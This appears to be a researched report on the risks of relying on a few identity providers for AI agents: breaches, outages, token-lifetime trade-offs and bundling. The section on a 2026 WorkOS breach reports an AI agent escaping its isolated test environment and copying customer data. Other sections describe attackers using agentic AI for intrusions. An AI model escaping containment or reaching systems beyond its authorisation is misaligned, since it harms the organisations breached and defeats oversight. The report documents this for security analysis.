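Microsoft's Agent ID Administrator role is meant to let staff manage a company's agents and nothing else. In February 2026 researchers at Silverfort, which sells identity security software, found that people with the role could also take over service principals unrelated to agents, including some with very wide permissions. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* suggests this happened because agent identities are themselves a kind of service principal, and the permission check probably did not distinguish them from other service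 principals.

An attacker needed an account with the role and could reach only the tenant where that account held it. The flaw was therefore far narrower than Mollema's, although it was present in every tenant that had assigned the role. Silverfort found at least one highly privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer environments it examined. Just over half had agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. Few had assigned the new role yet, which limited the exposure more than any safeguard did.

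Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March, and the fix had reached every customer by 9 April. The researchers describe no attack that used it. Such an attack would have been easy to miss because, as Paganini (2026) points out in *Microsoft fixes Entra ID flaw enabling privilege escalation*, a change in who owns a service principal can look like ordinary administration. Microsoft's documentation listed the role as privileged but the Entra console did not, so a company could have assigned it without enough care.

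### Salesloft's store of tokens

Salesloft, which is not an identity provider, has a product called Drift that puts an AI chat agent on a company's website. Drift sends promising visitors' details to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To do this, it used OAuth tokens that its customers had granted, and Salesloft held them all.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, Google's threat intelligence group, 2025) reports that intruders used those tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were genuine, so the intruders did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. According to the client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads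 to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that the intruders had been in its software development platform between March and June 2025.

Drift also connected to many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's storage service, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not tell them that attackers had stolen tokens. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

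On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, which closed that route for every customer at once. Limits on the tokens also reduced the damage in Google Workspace, where the intruders could read email only in the very few accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. But the copied Salesforce records contained credentials for other systems, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords, and Larsen and colleagues saw the intruders searching for them. Nobody has published a count of the break-ins that followed from those credentials.

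### Actual and potential harm

| Incident | Known effect | Potential reach | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Essentially every Exchange Online mailbox | The State Department, a customer |
| Okta support system, 2023 | Files from 134 customers, hijacked sessions at five, contact details of most support users | Customers whose uploaded files held valid session tokens | 1Password and BeyondTrust, both customers |
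| Entra internal tokens, 2025 | None known | Nearly every Entra tenant | An outside researcher |
| Agent ID Administrator role, 2026 | None known | Tenants that had assigned the role | Outside researchers |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Possibly more than 700 organisations | Every service that customers had connected to Drift | Salesloft, two days after the last known theft |

The incident that affected the most organisations was at Salesloft, which is not an identity provider. Its count is less certain than the others because it includes organisations that Google thought might have been affected, but it is about five times Okta's 134 and more than 30 times the 22 in the Microsoft case. Judged by known harm alone, the many suppliers that store companies' tokens are a greater concern than Entra or Okta.

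Both Microsoft failures that crossed from one tenant to another could have reached almost every customer, and no safeguard prevented that in either case. The Chinese group chose to attack few targets, and the person who found the 2025 flaw happened to be honest. That was luck, and the next attacker might want to disrupt as many companies as possible.

In four of the five cases, someone outside the company whose system had failed raised the alarm. Concentration can help with this, because a large provider has more customers who might notice a breach, and all of them benefit when one does. When the State Department complained, Microsoft's response also protected the other 21 organisations, most of which could not have detected the intrusion themselves. But customers benefit only if the provider acts on the complaint. Okta received one on the second day of its breach and was still looking for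 the cause two weeks later.

### Which breaches more providers would contain

Having more identity providers would have limited the damage from the signing key theft. A company normally accepts signatures only from its own provider, so if ten equal providers served the market, one stolen key would expose a tenth of it. Attackers would also have less reason to steal a key. More providers would make little difference to spies who want one official's email, since they need only the key of the provider that serves that official. But to collect mail from 22 organisations, they might have had to steal keys from several providers.

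Separating systems within one provider can limit a breach in much the same way as using several providers. Microsoft's consumer and business systems had different keys, and the theft would have affected only consumer accounts if the check between them had worked. Mollema thinks his flaw probably could not have been used to get from Microsoft's ordinary cloud into its national clouds, which are separate versions for particular governments, because they sign tokens with their own keys. Separate support systems also protected some Okta customers. The number of keys and systems that fail independently therefore matters more than the number of brands, but customers usually cannot see how well a provider has separated its own.

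The 2025 checking error was in Microsoft's own old interface, so customers of other providers were safe from it. Splitting customers among ten providers would have contained the error only if each provider wrote its own checks, and often they would not. The faulty check in 2023 involved development kits that both Microsoft and its partners used, and ten providers that built on one such kit could all make the same mistake on the same day. Separately written code can also fail in the same way, since most of the MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had the same kind of login flaw.

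Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, told SecurityWeek that organisations could reduce this kind of risk by spreading their systems across several clouds and keeping some on their own premises. That helps only if the systems do not share a login. If a company has data in three clouds that all accept its Entra accounts, a breach of Entra could expose all three.

Spreading customers across more providers would only partly reduce the risk from support-system breaches. With ten providers, a break-in at one support desk would expose only that provider's customers. But there would also be ten sets of employees who might save a password in the wrong place, and a smaller firm might take longer than the 18 days Okta took to discover its breach.

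Having more identity providers would hardly have changed the Agent ID Administrator flaw. It allowed someone inside one company's tenant to gain power over the rest of that tenant, and a company that uses a single provider is equally exposed however many others exist. A company could have protected itself by keeping its agents' accounts in a different system from its other service accounts, so that no role in one had any effect in the other, but it would then have had two systems to manage and secure.

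More chat agent suppliers would have limited the damage from the Salesloft breach, just as more identity providers would have limited the damage from the stolen key. More identity providers would not have helped at Salesloft, because its chat agent, Drift, held tokens from customers of every identity provider, and the intruders did not have to get past any of those providers.

Enterprise-managed authorisation would change this kind of theft but not prevent it. If Drift had used ID-JAGs, the stolen access tokens would have expired, perhaps within a day, and Salesforce would probably not have given Drift refresh tokens. But Drift would have held refresh tokens from its customers' identity providers. A thief who stole those and Drift's own credentials could have requested new ID-JAGs for every tool that each customer's administrator had approved for Drift, not just Salesforce. However, each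 customer could have cut Drift off from all these tools with one change at its identity provider, instead of searching through hundreds of possible connections.

### What agents add to a breach

Agents tend to have permissions that stay in force when nobody is working. After its breach, Okta introduced default limits of 12 hours on administrator sessions and 15 minutes on idle time, and an option to make administrators log in again if their session moves to a different network. These measures work because a person is there to log in again. An agent that sorts bug reports overnight has nobody to do this, so the same limits would stop its work. Companies often give agents long-lived credentials instead. An intruder who gets hold of one has longer to use it, and no employee will notice a strange login prompt.

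Microsoft's agent blueprints add another way for a breach to spread. A software vendor whose blueprint is used in many customers' tenants is in roughly Salesloft's position. A break-in at a small vendor could cause its customers to lose control of their agents, even if they all chose their identity provider carefully.

Delegation also lengthens the path an intruder can follow. In the Salesloft breach, the path ran from a chat agent's tokens to Salesforce records, and from passwords in those records towards cloud storage. A coding assistant might call an MCP server, which calls a customer database, which sends a request to a payment service. Each has a credential for the next, so a break-in at any of them exposes the services after it. Revoking the assistant's access at the identity provider does not cancel the credentials that the MCP server keeps for the database. An investigator has to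 reconstruct the path from several companies' logs.

Long chains also make misuse harder to recognise. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl", in which intruders move between systems through a central login with access the user already has, so nothing looks out of place. One of the few clues to misuse of Entra's internal tokens was a log entry that combined an administrator's login name with the name of a Microsoft service. Once agents routinely act for people, entries that name both a person and a program will be normal. They will then help reveal misuse only if logs also record which agent acted and on whose instructions, which many still do not.

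Attackers can also use AI agents to work faster. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an AI framework built for testing defences by attacking them. The group compromised an application from ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' IT, and abused application credentials across ConnectWise customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft's explanation that agents can work around the clock and try several ways in at the same time.

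Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the attack involved more than 2,250 tenants and 2,900 attempted logins a minute. If the attackers spread their attempts evenly, each tenant received little more than one a minute, which its own security staff could easily overlook. Most of the targeting failed, but Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in several cases the attackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours.

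Okta took 18 days to respond to its first warning, and Microsoft took ten to understand the warning it got from the State Department. Even good practice looks slow against an attacker who needs only three hours. If that attacker stole a 24-hour access token at the start, it would still be valid for 21 hours after the attack was finished. A one-hour token would force the attacker to return to the identity provider at least twice, and the provider could refuse access each time if a person or an automatic rule had noticed the intrusion by then.

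Finally, agents change what an intruder can do. In the three thefts, the intruders mostly read and copied data. An intruder who controls an agent that pays suppliers or changes software can do damage that outlasts the break-in, using an identity authorised to make those payments or changes. Intruders could already do this with powerful administrator accounts, but companies have few of those and watch them closely, whereas they may have hundreds of agents.

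The risk of a breach at an identity provider does not justify leaving agents on stored keys. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets. They then signed in as the applications and ran agents inside the organisations that owned them, without having to breach an identity provider. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an October breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of its users. Entra's agent identities leave developers with fewer keys to publish by mistake. Companies that move agents to an identity provider are likely to suffer fewer of these everyday thefts but be more exposed to a rare failure of the provider.

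### A 2026 breach at an identity company

There appears to be no public report of a 2026 breach in which intruders reached customers' agents through their identity provider. One could still come to light, since Okta took two months to establish how much its intruder had taken. The closest known case is at WorkOS, which sells software companies login services, including a product that handles authorisation for MCP servers.

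WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework to get into an internal application used by the company's sales team. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) identified the intruder as an AI agent. A security researcher had been running ARTEX on a cybersecurity benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and found WorkOS by itself. The researcher came forward, provided technical evidence and confirmed deleting the data.

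The agent took business contact details, summaries of sales calls and support conversations, and some information about how customers used WorkOS products. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached the login services or the data in them. The application was on an old platform that lacked the company's newer safeguards, and anyone on the internet could send requests to it. It also accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS discovered the breach only after the copying had finished, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system.

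## What stops when a provider goes down

When an identity provider goes down, it cannot log anyone in, sign an ID-JAG or renew a credential, so agents lose access as their tokens expire. How quickly they lose access depends mostly on how long the tokens last and on what each tool does when it cannot check a permission.

### What an agent can still do

While the identity provider is down, the coding assistant from the earlier example can keep reading bug reports until its access token expires, because the tracker validates the token itself. After that the assistant needs a new ID-JAG and cannot get one. Its refresh token may be valid for another ten days, but only the identity provider can exchange it.

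| What the agent relies on | While the identity provider is down |
|---|---|
| An access token it already holds | Works until it expires |
| An ID-JAG it has not yet redeemed | Works for the few minutes before it expires, if the tool's authorisation server has a stored copy of the provider's public keys |
| A refresh token from the identity provider | Does not work |
| A token from an ordinary consent screen | Works, and the tool can usually renew it alone |
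| A stored key | Works |
| A first login, or a permission the agent did not have before | Does not work |

An agent with a Microsoft Entra agent identity depends on its provider more directly, because Entra also issues the access tokens. An agent that logs in to the tool's own authorisation server as itself can usually keep working when the identity provider is down.

When a provider goes down, the access most likely to keep working is the kind security teams are trying to remove, such as old stored keys. A developer whose key still works during an outage has a good reason to keep it.

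During an outage, administrators also cannot block an agent at the provider, so they have to stop a misbehaving agent by cancelling its token at each tool. They may be unable to do this if their own logins to those tools go through the same provider.

### Choosing a token lifetime

Suppose every access token lasts for a time L, and agents' tokens expire at moments spread evenly over that period. After the identity provider has been down for a time t, a share t/L of the agents has lost access, until t reaches L and all of them have. After 30 minutes, half the agents have stopped if tokens last one hour, compared with about 2% if tokens last 24 hours.

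The average stoppage per agent is the area under that curve. If the outage lasts for a time T that is shorter than L, the area is a triangle of width T and height T/L, which gives T²/(2L). If T is longer than L, tokens last an average of L/2 into the outage, so the average stoppage is T − L/2. A 90-minute outage therefore stops each agent for an average of 90 − 30 = 60 minutes with one-hour tokens, and 90²/(2 × 1,440) = 2.8 minutes with 24-hour tokens. The 2.8-minute average combines the 94% of agents that lose nothing with the 6% that lose up to 90 minutes, or 45 on average.

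Longer tokens also delay revocation.

| Token lifetime | Average stoppage, 90-minute outage | Average stoppage, 8-hour outage | Longest a revoked agent keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88 minutes | Almost 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 8 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 hours | Under 3 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 24 hours |

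As long as tokens outlast the outage, doubling their lifetime halves the average stoppage but doubles the time a revoked agent may keep working. The best lifetime depends on the cost of each. Let L be the token lifetime and T the length of an outage, both in hours. Let a be the number of outages a year multiplied by the cost of an hour's stoppage for one agent. Let b be the chance that the company has to revoke an agent in a given year, multiplied by the cost of each hour the agent keeps access afterwards. The average stoppage is T²/2L and a revoked agent keeps access for L/2 on average, so the yearly cost per agent is aT²/2L + bL/2. When a is greater than b, this is lowest at L = T√(a/b). When b is greater, the shortest practical lifetime is best.

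Suppose there are two 90-minute outages a year and an idle agent costs $20 an hour, so a is 40. If one agent in 50 needs revoking each year and each further hour of its access costs $500, b is 10 and the best token lifetime is three hours. If the agent can make payments and an hour of misuse costs $5,000, b is 100, and the company should accept the outages and keep token lifetimes short. A single lifetime for all agents is therefore a poor choice, because a search assistant and a payments agent need different ones.

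Tokens may not expire evenly over time. If a whole office starts its assistants at nine o'clock with eight-hour tokens, the tokens all expire at five, and an outage at that moment stops all the assistants. Renewing tokens early shortens the average stoppage. An agent that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so its average stoppage in a 90-minute outage falls from 60 minutes to 45. It can still keep access for up to one hour after revocation, but the average rises from 30 minutes to 45.

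Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation eases this trade-off. When Entra revokes a user's session, it notifies the tool, which would otherwise have to wait for the token to expire. Virtualization Review's *Resilient Identity Foundation* reports that Exchange Online acts on such notices within minutes, and that Microsoft extended the default renewal interval from one hour to 24 hours for applications that support the feature. The longer interval shortens stoppages for those applications, while the notices avoid most of the delay in revocation. The feature works only where the tool's developer has built it in, and Entra probably could not send the notices during its own outage.

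### Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, one fault stopped permission checks at two large companies. In *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes, a network monitoring firm, describes Google's Service Control system, which authorises every request that programs make to Google's cloud services. Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May, according to a copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing company. The code had no proper error handling. Google released it region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so it never ran during the gradual release.

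An automated quota update then introduced such a change, and Google's systems copied it around the world almost instantly. Service Control crashed repeatedly. According to Google's notice, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the outage lasted three hours. Most regions recovered within two hours, after Google bypassed the quota check, but the us-central1 region took longer because its policy database became overloaded.

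Every request passes through Service Control, so a valid token would not have helped an agent that called a Google service that afternoon. In the calculation above, checking every request amounts to a token lifetime of zero, which allows instant revocation but exposes agents to the full length of every outage. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, machines that were already running mostly kept running, but customers lost the ability to make changes or calls. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, which hosts software code, lists Google's identity and access service among more than 40 that failed.

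Cloudflare's login service, Cloudflare Access, failed the same day because it depended on Google's cloud. Access checks employees' identities before letting them into their company's applications, using rules and user information from an internal store called Workers KV. The company's own report, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025), explains that a third-party cloud provided part of the storage behind Workers KV, and CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies it as Google's. Cloudflare's engineers saw the first failures at 17:52 UTC, three minutes after the start time of Google's outage.

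Every identity-based login through Cloudflare Access failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare had designed Access to fail closed, meaning it refuses requests it cannot check. Logins that used a service token, a fixed credential for programs, kept working because they did not need user information. In a related Cloudflare product, users with a valid token kept working, but those who had to renew one could not. An agent with its own stored credential would therefore have kept working through the outage, while an employee, or an agent that needed an employee's login, would not.

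The same dependency disabled some of the emergency tools. Cloudflare's customers have an override that disconnects all their staff devices from its network at once, but it relied on Workers KV and stopped working. Customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel by password, Google account or company single sign-on, because each method used a different component that depended on Workers KV. Customers with an API key could still change their settings through the API.

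Cloudflare was moving Workers KV to sturdier storage and had removed one storage supplier as part of the work, which left a gap in its backup coverage. Robinson and Trautmann describe the system's later redesign in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*. Customers would have had trouble learning beforehand that their login service needed Google, so a company that used Cloudflare for access and Google for its data would have counted two separate suppliers.

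### Refusing, allowing or reusing the last answer

Failing open, the opposite of Cloudflare's choice, means allowing requests when the system cannot check them. An agent that searches public documents could fail open at little risk. For an agent that changes bank details, failing open would let an attacker remove the permission check by knocking out the identity provider. Failing closed, which means blocking unchecked requests, lets the same attacker stop every agent but gives nobody access. Companies will reasonably prefer to fail closed for most tasks, so they will need a plan for the work that stops.

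Cloudflare chose to let another of its products, Turnstile, fail partly open that day. Turnstile tests whether visitors are people or bots. When it could not complete its checks, Cloudflare switched some of them off to avoid locking visitors out of websites. While those checks were off, Turnstile would accept the same valid token several times, which an attacker could have exploited.

Systems can also reuse the last answer they received. On 30 September 2026, some of Microsoft's network gateways restarted and could not fetch their settings from an overloaded central service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded the last settings that had worked, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). They reconnected at 22:36 UTC, more than three and a half hours before Microsoft fully repaired the central service.

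Entra does something similar for logins. Since 2021 Microsoft has run a backup authentication system on separate infrastructure and network paths. Virtualization Review reports that it stores tokens and sessions for up to three days and constantly handles a small share of ordinary logins, which lets Microsoft check that it works. If the main system fails, the backup uses these records to keep existing sessions going. It covers Microsoft's own services and many others.

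The backup does not create accounts or change group memberships. An agent that started for the first time during an outage would have no stored session, and an administrator could not narrow an agent's access by moving it to another group. The backup also relies on a decision up to three days old. This is safe only if little has changed since, but the trade-off is worthwhile for most agents on most days.

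### When Entra fails

Microsoft divides Entra into 117 separate cells, none of which carries more than 2% of the traffic, according to Virtualization Review. A fault inside one cell should therefore affect at most 2% of the traffic. The cells give much less protection against a fault in something they share, and such faults caused both of Entra's well-documented outages in 2025.

TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes concerning issue with its Entra ID authentication tool* (2025) reports that the outage of 25 February began when Microsoft was deleting duplicate DNS records, which translate internet names into network addresses, and removed a name that its login process needed. Computers that had recently looked up the name kept the result for up to five minutes, so failures built up gradually, as they would among agents whose tokens were expiring. The outage affected Seamless SSO, which logs staff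 in automatically on company computers, and a tool that copies accounts from a company's own directory into Entra.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that the incident began at 16:42 UTC and lasted 8 hours and 33 minutes, although engineers had ended about 94% of the customer impact by 18:35. The company's first account covered only 17:18 to 18:35. Agents with their own Entra identities were probably little affected, because they don't log in through Seamless SSO, but an agent waiting for an employee to log in could have been stuck.

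On 29 October 2025 Entra failed because of a problem with a shared service, which Virtualization Review identifies as Azure Front Door, the service that directs incoming web traffic to Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft (2025) attributes the outage, which lasted from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC, to a faulty configuration change. An earlier notice from Microsoft (2025) lists Entra among the affected services, along with Exchange Online and Teams. The backup system had been running for four years by then, but it did not fully protect customers. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the failure affected an airline, an airport and a telecoms company, but appeared less disruptive than the Amazon Web Services outage a week earlier.

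A more recent case is less certain. Messageware (2026), which sells protection for email servers and so has an interest in such stories, wrote that Microsoft 365 failed for many users on 31 August 2026 and that the trouble spread to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It said Microsoft pointed to a core authentication configuration inside Exchange Online. If this is right, it is the closest case on record to a login fault stopping a major AI assistant, although the fault lay in how one product handled logins.

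Google Cloud (2026) reported that an outage on 20 August, centred on its Oregon region, disrupted identity and access management along with storage and computing. The outage lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Published uptime figures are a poor guide to how outages affect a particular customer. Microsoft reports Entra's monthly uptime for the service as a whole, and Virtualization Review notes that one customer could be down for a full day without changing that figure. Administrators can look up their own tenant's uptime, which is the figure they should use.

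### Services in a row

An agent usually depends on several services at once. The coding assistant needs the identity provider, the tracker's authorisation server, the tracker and the AI model. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are working 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time. The assistant is then unavailable for about 35 hours a year, compared with just under nine for each service.

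The assistant needs the identity provider and the tracker's authorisation server only when it renews its tokens, so it can keep working through some of their downtime. If all that downtime came in 90-minute outages, one-hour tokens would carry the assistant through a third of it and 24-hour tokens through 97%. The assistant would then be down for about 29 hours a year with one-hour tokens and 18 with 24-hour ones. In both cases, 17.5 of those hours come from the tracker and the model, which it needs constantly. Outages at the identity provider therefore cause a fairly small part of a single agent's downtime. The larger concern is that so many companies' agents depend on the provider at the same time.

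A second supplier improves availability only if either supplier can do the job alone. Some companies use Entra for passwords and Duo, a Cisco product, for the second step of login, so they need both suppliers to be up. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2026) reproduces a February notice in which Microsoft reported that customers in North America with this arrangement had trouble reaching Microsoft 365.

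The calculation also assumes that the four services fail at different times. If they all ran on one cloud and failed only when it did, the assistant would be available 99.9% of the time rather than 99.6%. A company thus gets the best uptime by running everything on one cloud, which also makes a correlated failure across many companies more likely.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The largest recent example of such a failure came on 12 November 2026, when Exchange Online, which holds companies' mailboxes and calendars, became unreachable for most of its users. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, counted more than 70 affected countries. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarises Microsoft's final report, gives the period of impact as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day,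 or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, wrote that service to his own organisation began to return sooner, after nearly 18 hours.

Microsoft's explanation changed several times. During the repair it referred to an "upstream authentication/routing configuration", which sounded like a login problem, and later that day it blamed a network capacity upgrade. It also ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to Exchange Online. The defect was in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows.

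An update in July had introduced the defect. Citing the preliminary report, Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that parts of a Windows process ended up waiting for one another, which used up a server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines, so the update passed and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

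Three ordinary conditions then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North America was at its busiest. Microsoft wrote that the gateways would normally have coped. But as servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

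Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back online. Microsoft's usual rollback methods could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier, and its automatic recovery was not built for so broad a failure. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

According to Microsoft, the outage affected not only email but also services including Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive, its Defender security products and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which needs mailbox data for some features. Kehoe (2026) reports in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that Downdetector, an outage-tracking site run by Kehoe's employer, received 7.7 million complaints in 60 hours. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. Companies that ran their own Exchange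 servers were unaffected.

Some of the security tools failed partly open. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that the feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late. When Microsoft could not check a link, some users could skip the check, depending on their employer's policy. An agent that opened links in email would have needed a rule for whether to skip the check, and skipping would have been the obvious way to finish its task.

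The defect was in servers that handle traffic after login, and Entra is not on Microsoft's list of affected services, so this was not an identity failure. An agent that had a valid token or could renew one would still have failed to read a mailbox. Customers who logged in through Okta would have lost their email too.

The outage is still relevant to identity providers because it shows how a gradual release can miss a defect that appears only under unusual load. Entra also relies on gradual releases, and in 2020 a hidden bug sent a test version to all its users at once and caused a global outage, according to Virtualization Review. But the November failure is weak evidence about how long Entra would be down today, because Entra already has its cells and its backup. The gateways passed the failure from server to server, and Microsoft plans to split them into separate pools by early 2027, according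 to Estadão's *Microsoft admite que pane no Outlook fez emails serem perdidos* (2026).

If an identity provider without a backup were down for as long as Exchange Online was, long-lived tokens would help much less than in a short outage. Agents with 24-hour tokens would lose almost 12 hours on average, and nearly all of them would have stopped before the outage ended.

### Agents that stop unnoticed

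Operators have documented outages that stopped AI services, though none of these began at an identity provider. On 12 June 2025 every request to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, failed. On 29 September 2026 Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, which hosts customers' agents, failed intermittently for almost six hours in its Swedish region, although the agents' permissions were in order. A software deployment had emptied the stores of customers' account settings at a busy hour, and lookups rose to about 20 times their normal level. Automatic health checks then kept restarting servers that were only overloaded.

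No operator appears to have reported agents stopping because they could not renew their access. Some probably stopped for this reason on 29 October 2025, when Entra was down for hours, but Microsoft's notices list services and do not count agents.

Such stoppages are also easy to miss. Downdetector's 7.7 million complaints came from people who had tried to open their email, but nobody is waiting for an agent that sorts bug reports overnight. If it cannot renew its token at 2 a.m., the first sign may be an unsorted list at 9 a.m. To catch this sooner, a company would need alerts for missing work as well as for errors that agents report.

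An outage can also leave gaps in records while work continues. During Cloudflare's outage, some engineers' open sessions on company servers continued, but Cloudflare could not save the logs of the commands they typed. Updates to user accounts from customers' identity providers also failed, and some providers may have needed a manual resynchronisation afterwards. If a company had removed someone's access that afternoon, the change might not have reached Cloudflare until that resynchronisation. A company that relies on central logs to supervise its agents could lose the records for the hours it most wants to examine.

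People often blame the wrong service during an outage, and agents may do the same. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their usual level during the Microsoft outage, probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders suspected Gmail. An agent that gets an error when renewing a token has to work out whether it has lost its permission or the provider is down. If it guesses wrong, it might abandon the task or look for another credential that still works.

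An outage can also interrupt a task halfway. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, but its token for the accounting system expires before it can record the payment, and it cannot get a new one during the outage. When access returns, the agent may find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again, unless the payment system recognises the duplicate. Short-lived tokens make these interruptions more common, so agents that use them need a way to check what they have already done.

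Recovery is also dangerous, because every waiting agent tries to renew its token at once. Waiting traffic repeatedly brought down Microsoft's gateways in November, and Cloudflare now plans to restore its systems in stages to avoid the same problem. After a 90-minute outage, all the agents with one-hour tokens would be waiting, compared with 6% of those with 24-hour tokens. One-hour tokens would therefore expose the identity provider to 16 times as many requests when it was least able to handle them.

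## How a provider can use its position against rivals and customers

An identity provider can harm its customers even when its service works perfectly. If its owner also sells AI agents, office software or security tools, the owner can use its control over access to favour those products. It can also raise prices once leaving would be expensive for customers. This is the commercial form of capture, in which the owner of a central position uses it for purposes its customers did not choose.

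Microsoft has the most opportunity, because it sells an identity service (Entra), office software that many agents need to reach, and its own AI assistant (Copilot). Okta mainly sells identity services, so it has fewer products to favour, but it led the design of the standard for giving agents permission through an identity provider. The public evidence on how both companies package and price agent identity is good. Evidence on the other methods is thin, and much of it comes from competitors.

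### Bundles and prices

Microsoft sells Entra Agent ID as part of Agent 365, which costs €13 per user per month on a yearly contract, or as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 office suite. A company can buy Agent 365 without any other Microsoft licence, but it may then lose some security functions. When an agent acts for an employee, Entra's access rules apply only if that employee has a Microsoft 365 E3 licence. Entra's risk detection requires an E5 licence, and controls over which employees may delegate work to an agent require a separate governance product.

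There is a technical reason for this, since Entra evaluates these agents partly by the employee's login. But a company that uses Google for email and Okta for logins gets less for its €13 than one that already buys Microsoft's office software.

In its September 2025 announcements, Okta (2025) priced Okta for AI Agents per "workload principal", the account under which a program acts. At Microsoft's price of €13 per employee, a company with 1,000 employees pays €13,000 a month. To match that total, a per-agent seller would have to charge €26 per agent if the company had 500 agents, but €1.30 if it had 10,000. Per-employee pricing therefore becomes hard for a per-agent seller to match as agents multiply, and it suits a supplier that already bills for every employee.

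Okta also charges extra for some of the oversight that makes a central provider attractive. Every customer can see a list of its agents for free, but needs a paid product, Okta for AI Agents, to connect agents to one another or manage them from creation to retirement. Recording which person is responsible for an agent requires either that product or Okta's governance product.

Bundling can exclude a competitor even when nobody has to buy the bundle. Suppose a provider charges €40 per user for office software, €13 for agent identity and €45 for both. A customer that needs the office software anyway pays only €5 more for agent identity. A rival that spends €8 per user to provide the same service would have to sell at a loss to match that price. Some US courts check for this by subtracting the whole discount, here €8, from the price of the product that faces competition. If the result, €5, is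 below the seller's own cost of providing that product, the bundle could exclude a rival that is just as efficient. Outsiders could do this subtraction for Microsoft 365 E7 from price lists, but only Microsoft knows its costs.

### Favouring its own agents and charging others

Any agent that reads a Microsoft 365 mailbox needs a token from Entra, whoever made the agent. Microsoft could make access easier for Copilot by giving it wider permissions, switching it on by default or requiring fewer steps from administrators.

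One documented difference in treatment is that administrators have to register outside applications with Microsoft's Entra by hand. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) notes that Entra does not support dynamic client registration, the automatic sign-up that Zhou and colleagues found flawed on nearly every server they tested. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because there is a good security reason to leave the feature out, and Entra now automatically issues identities to agents from several competing platforms.

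One competitor, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026), told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, that Microsoft's identity, office and AI products operate together and that the CMA should assess them as one. Microsoft (2026) replied in its submission that Copilot is an optional paid extra, and that agents from Google, Anthropic and Salesforce can use the same interfaces as Microsoft's. Even if that is right, default settings and prominent buttons could steer customers towards Copilot.

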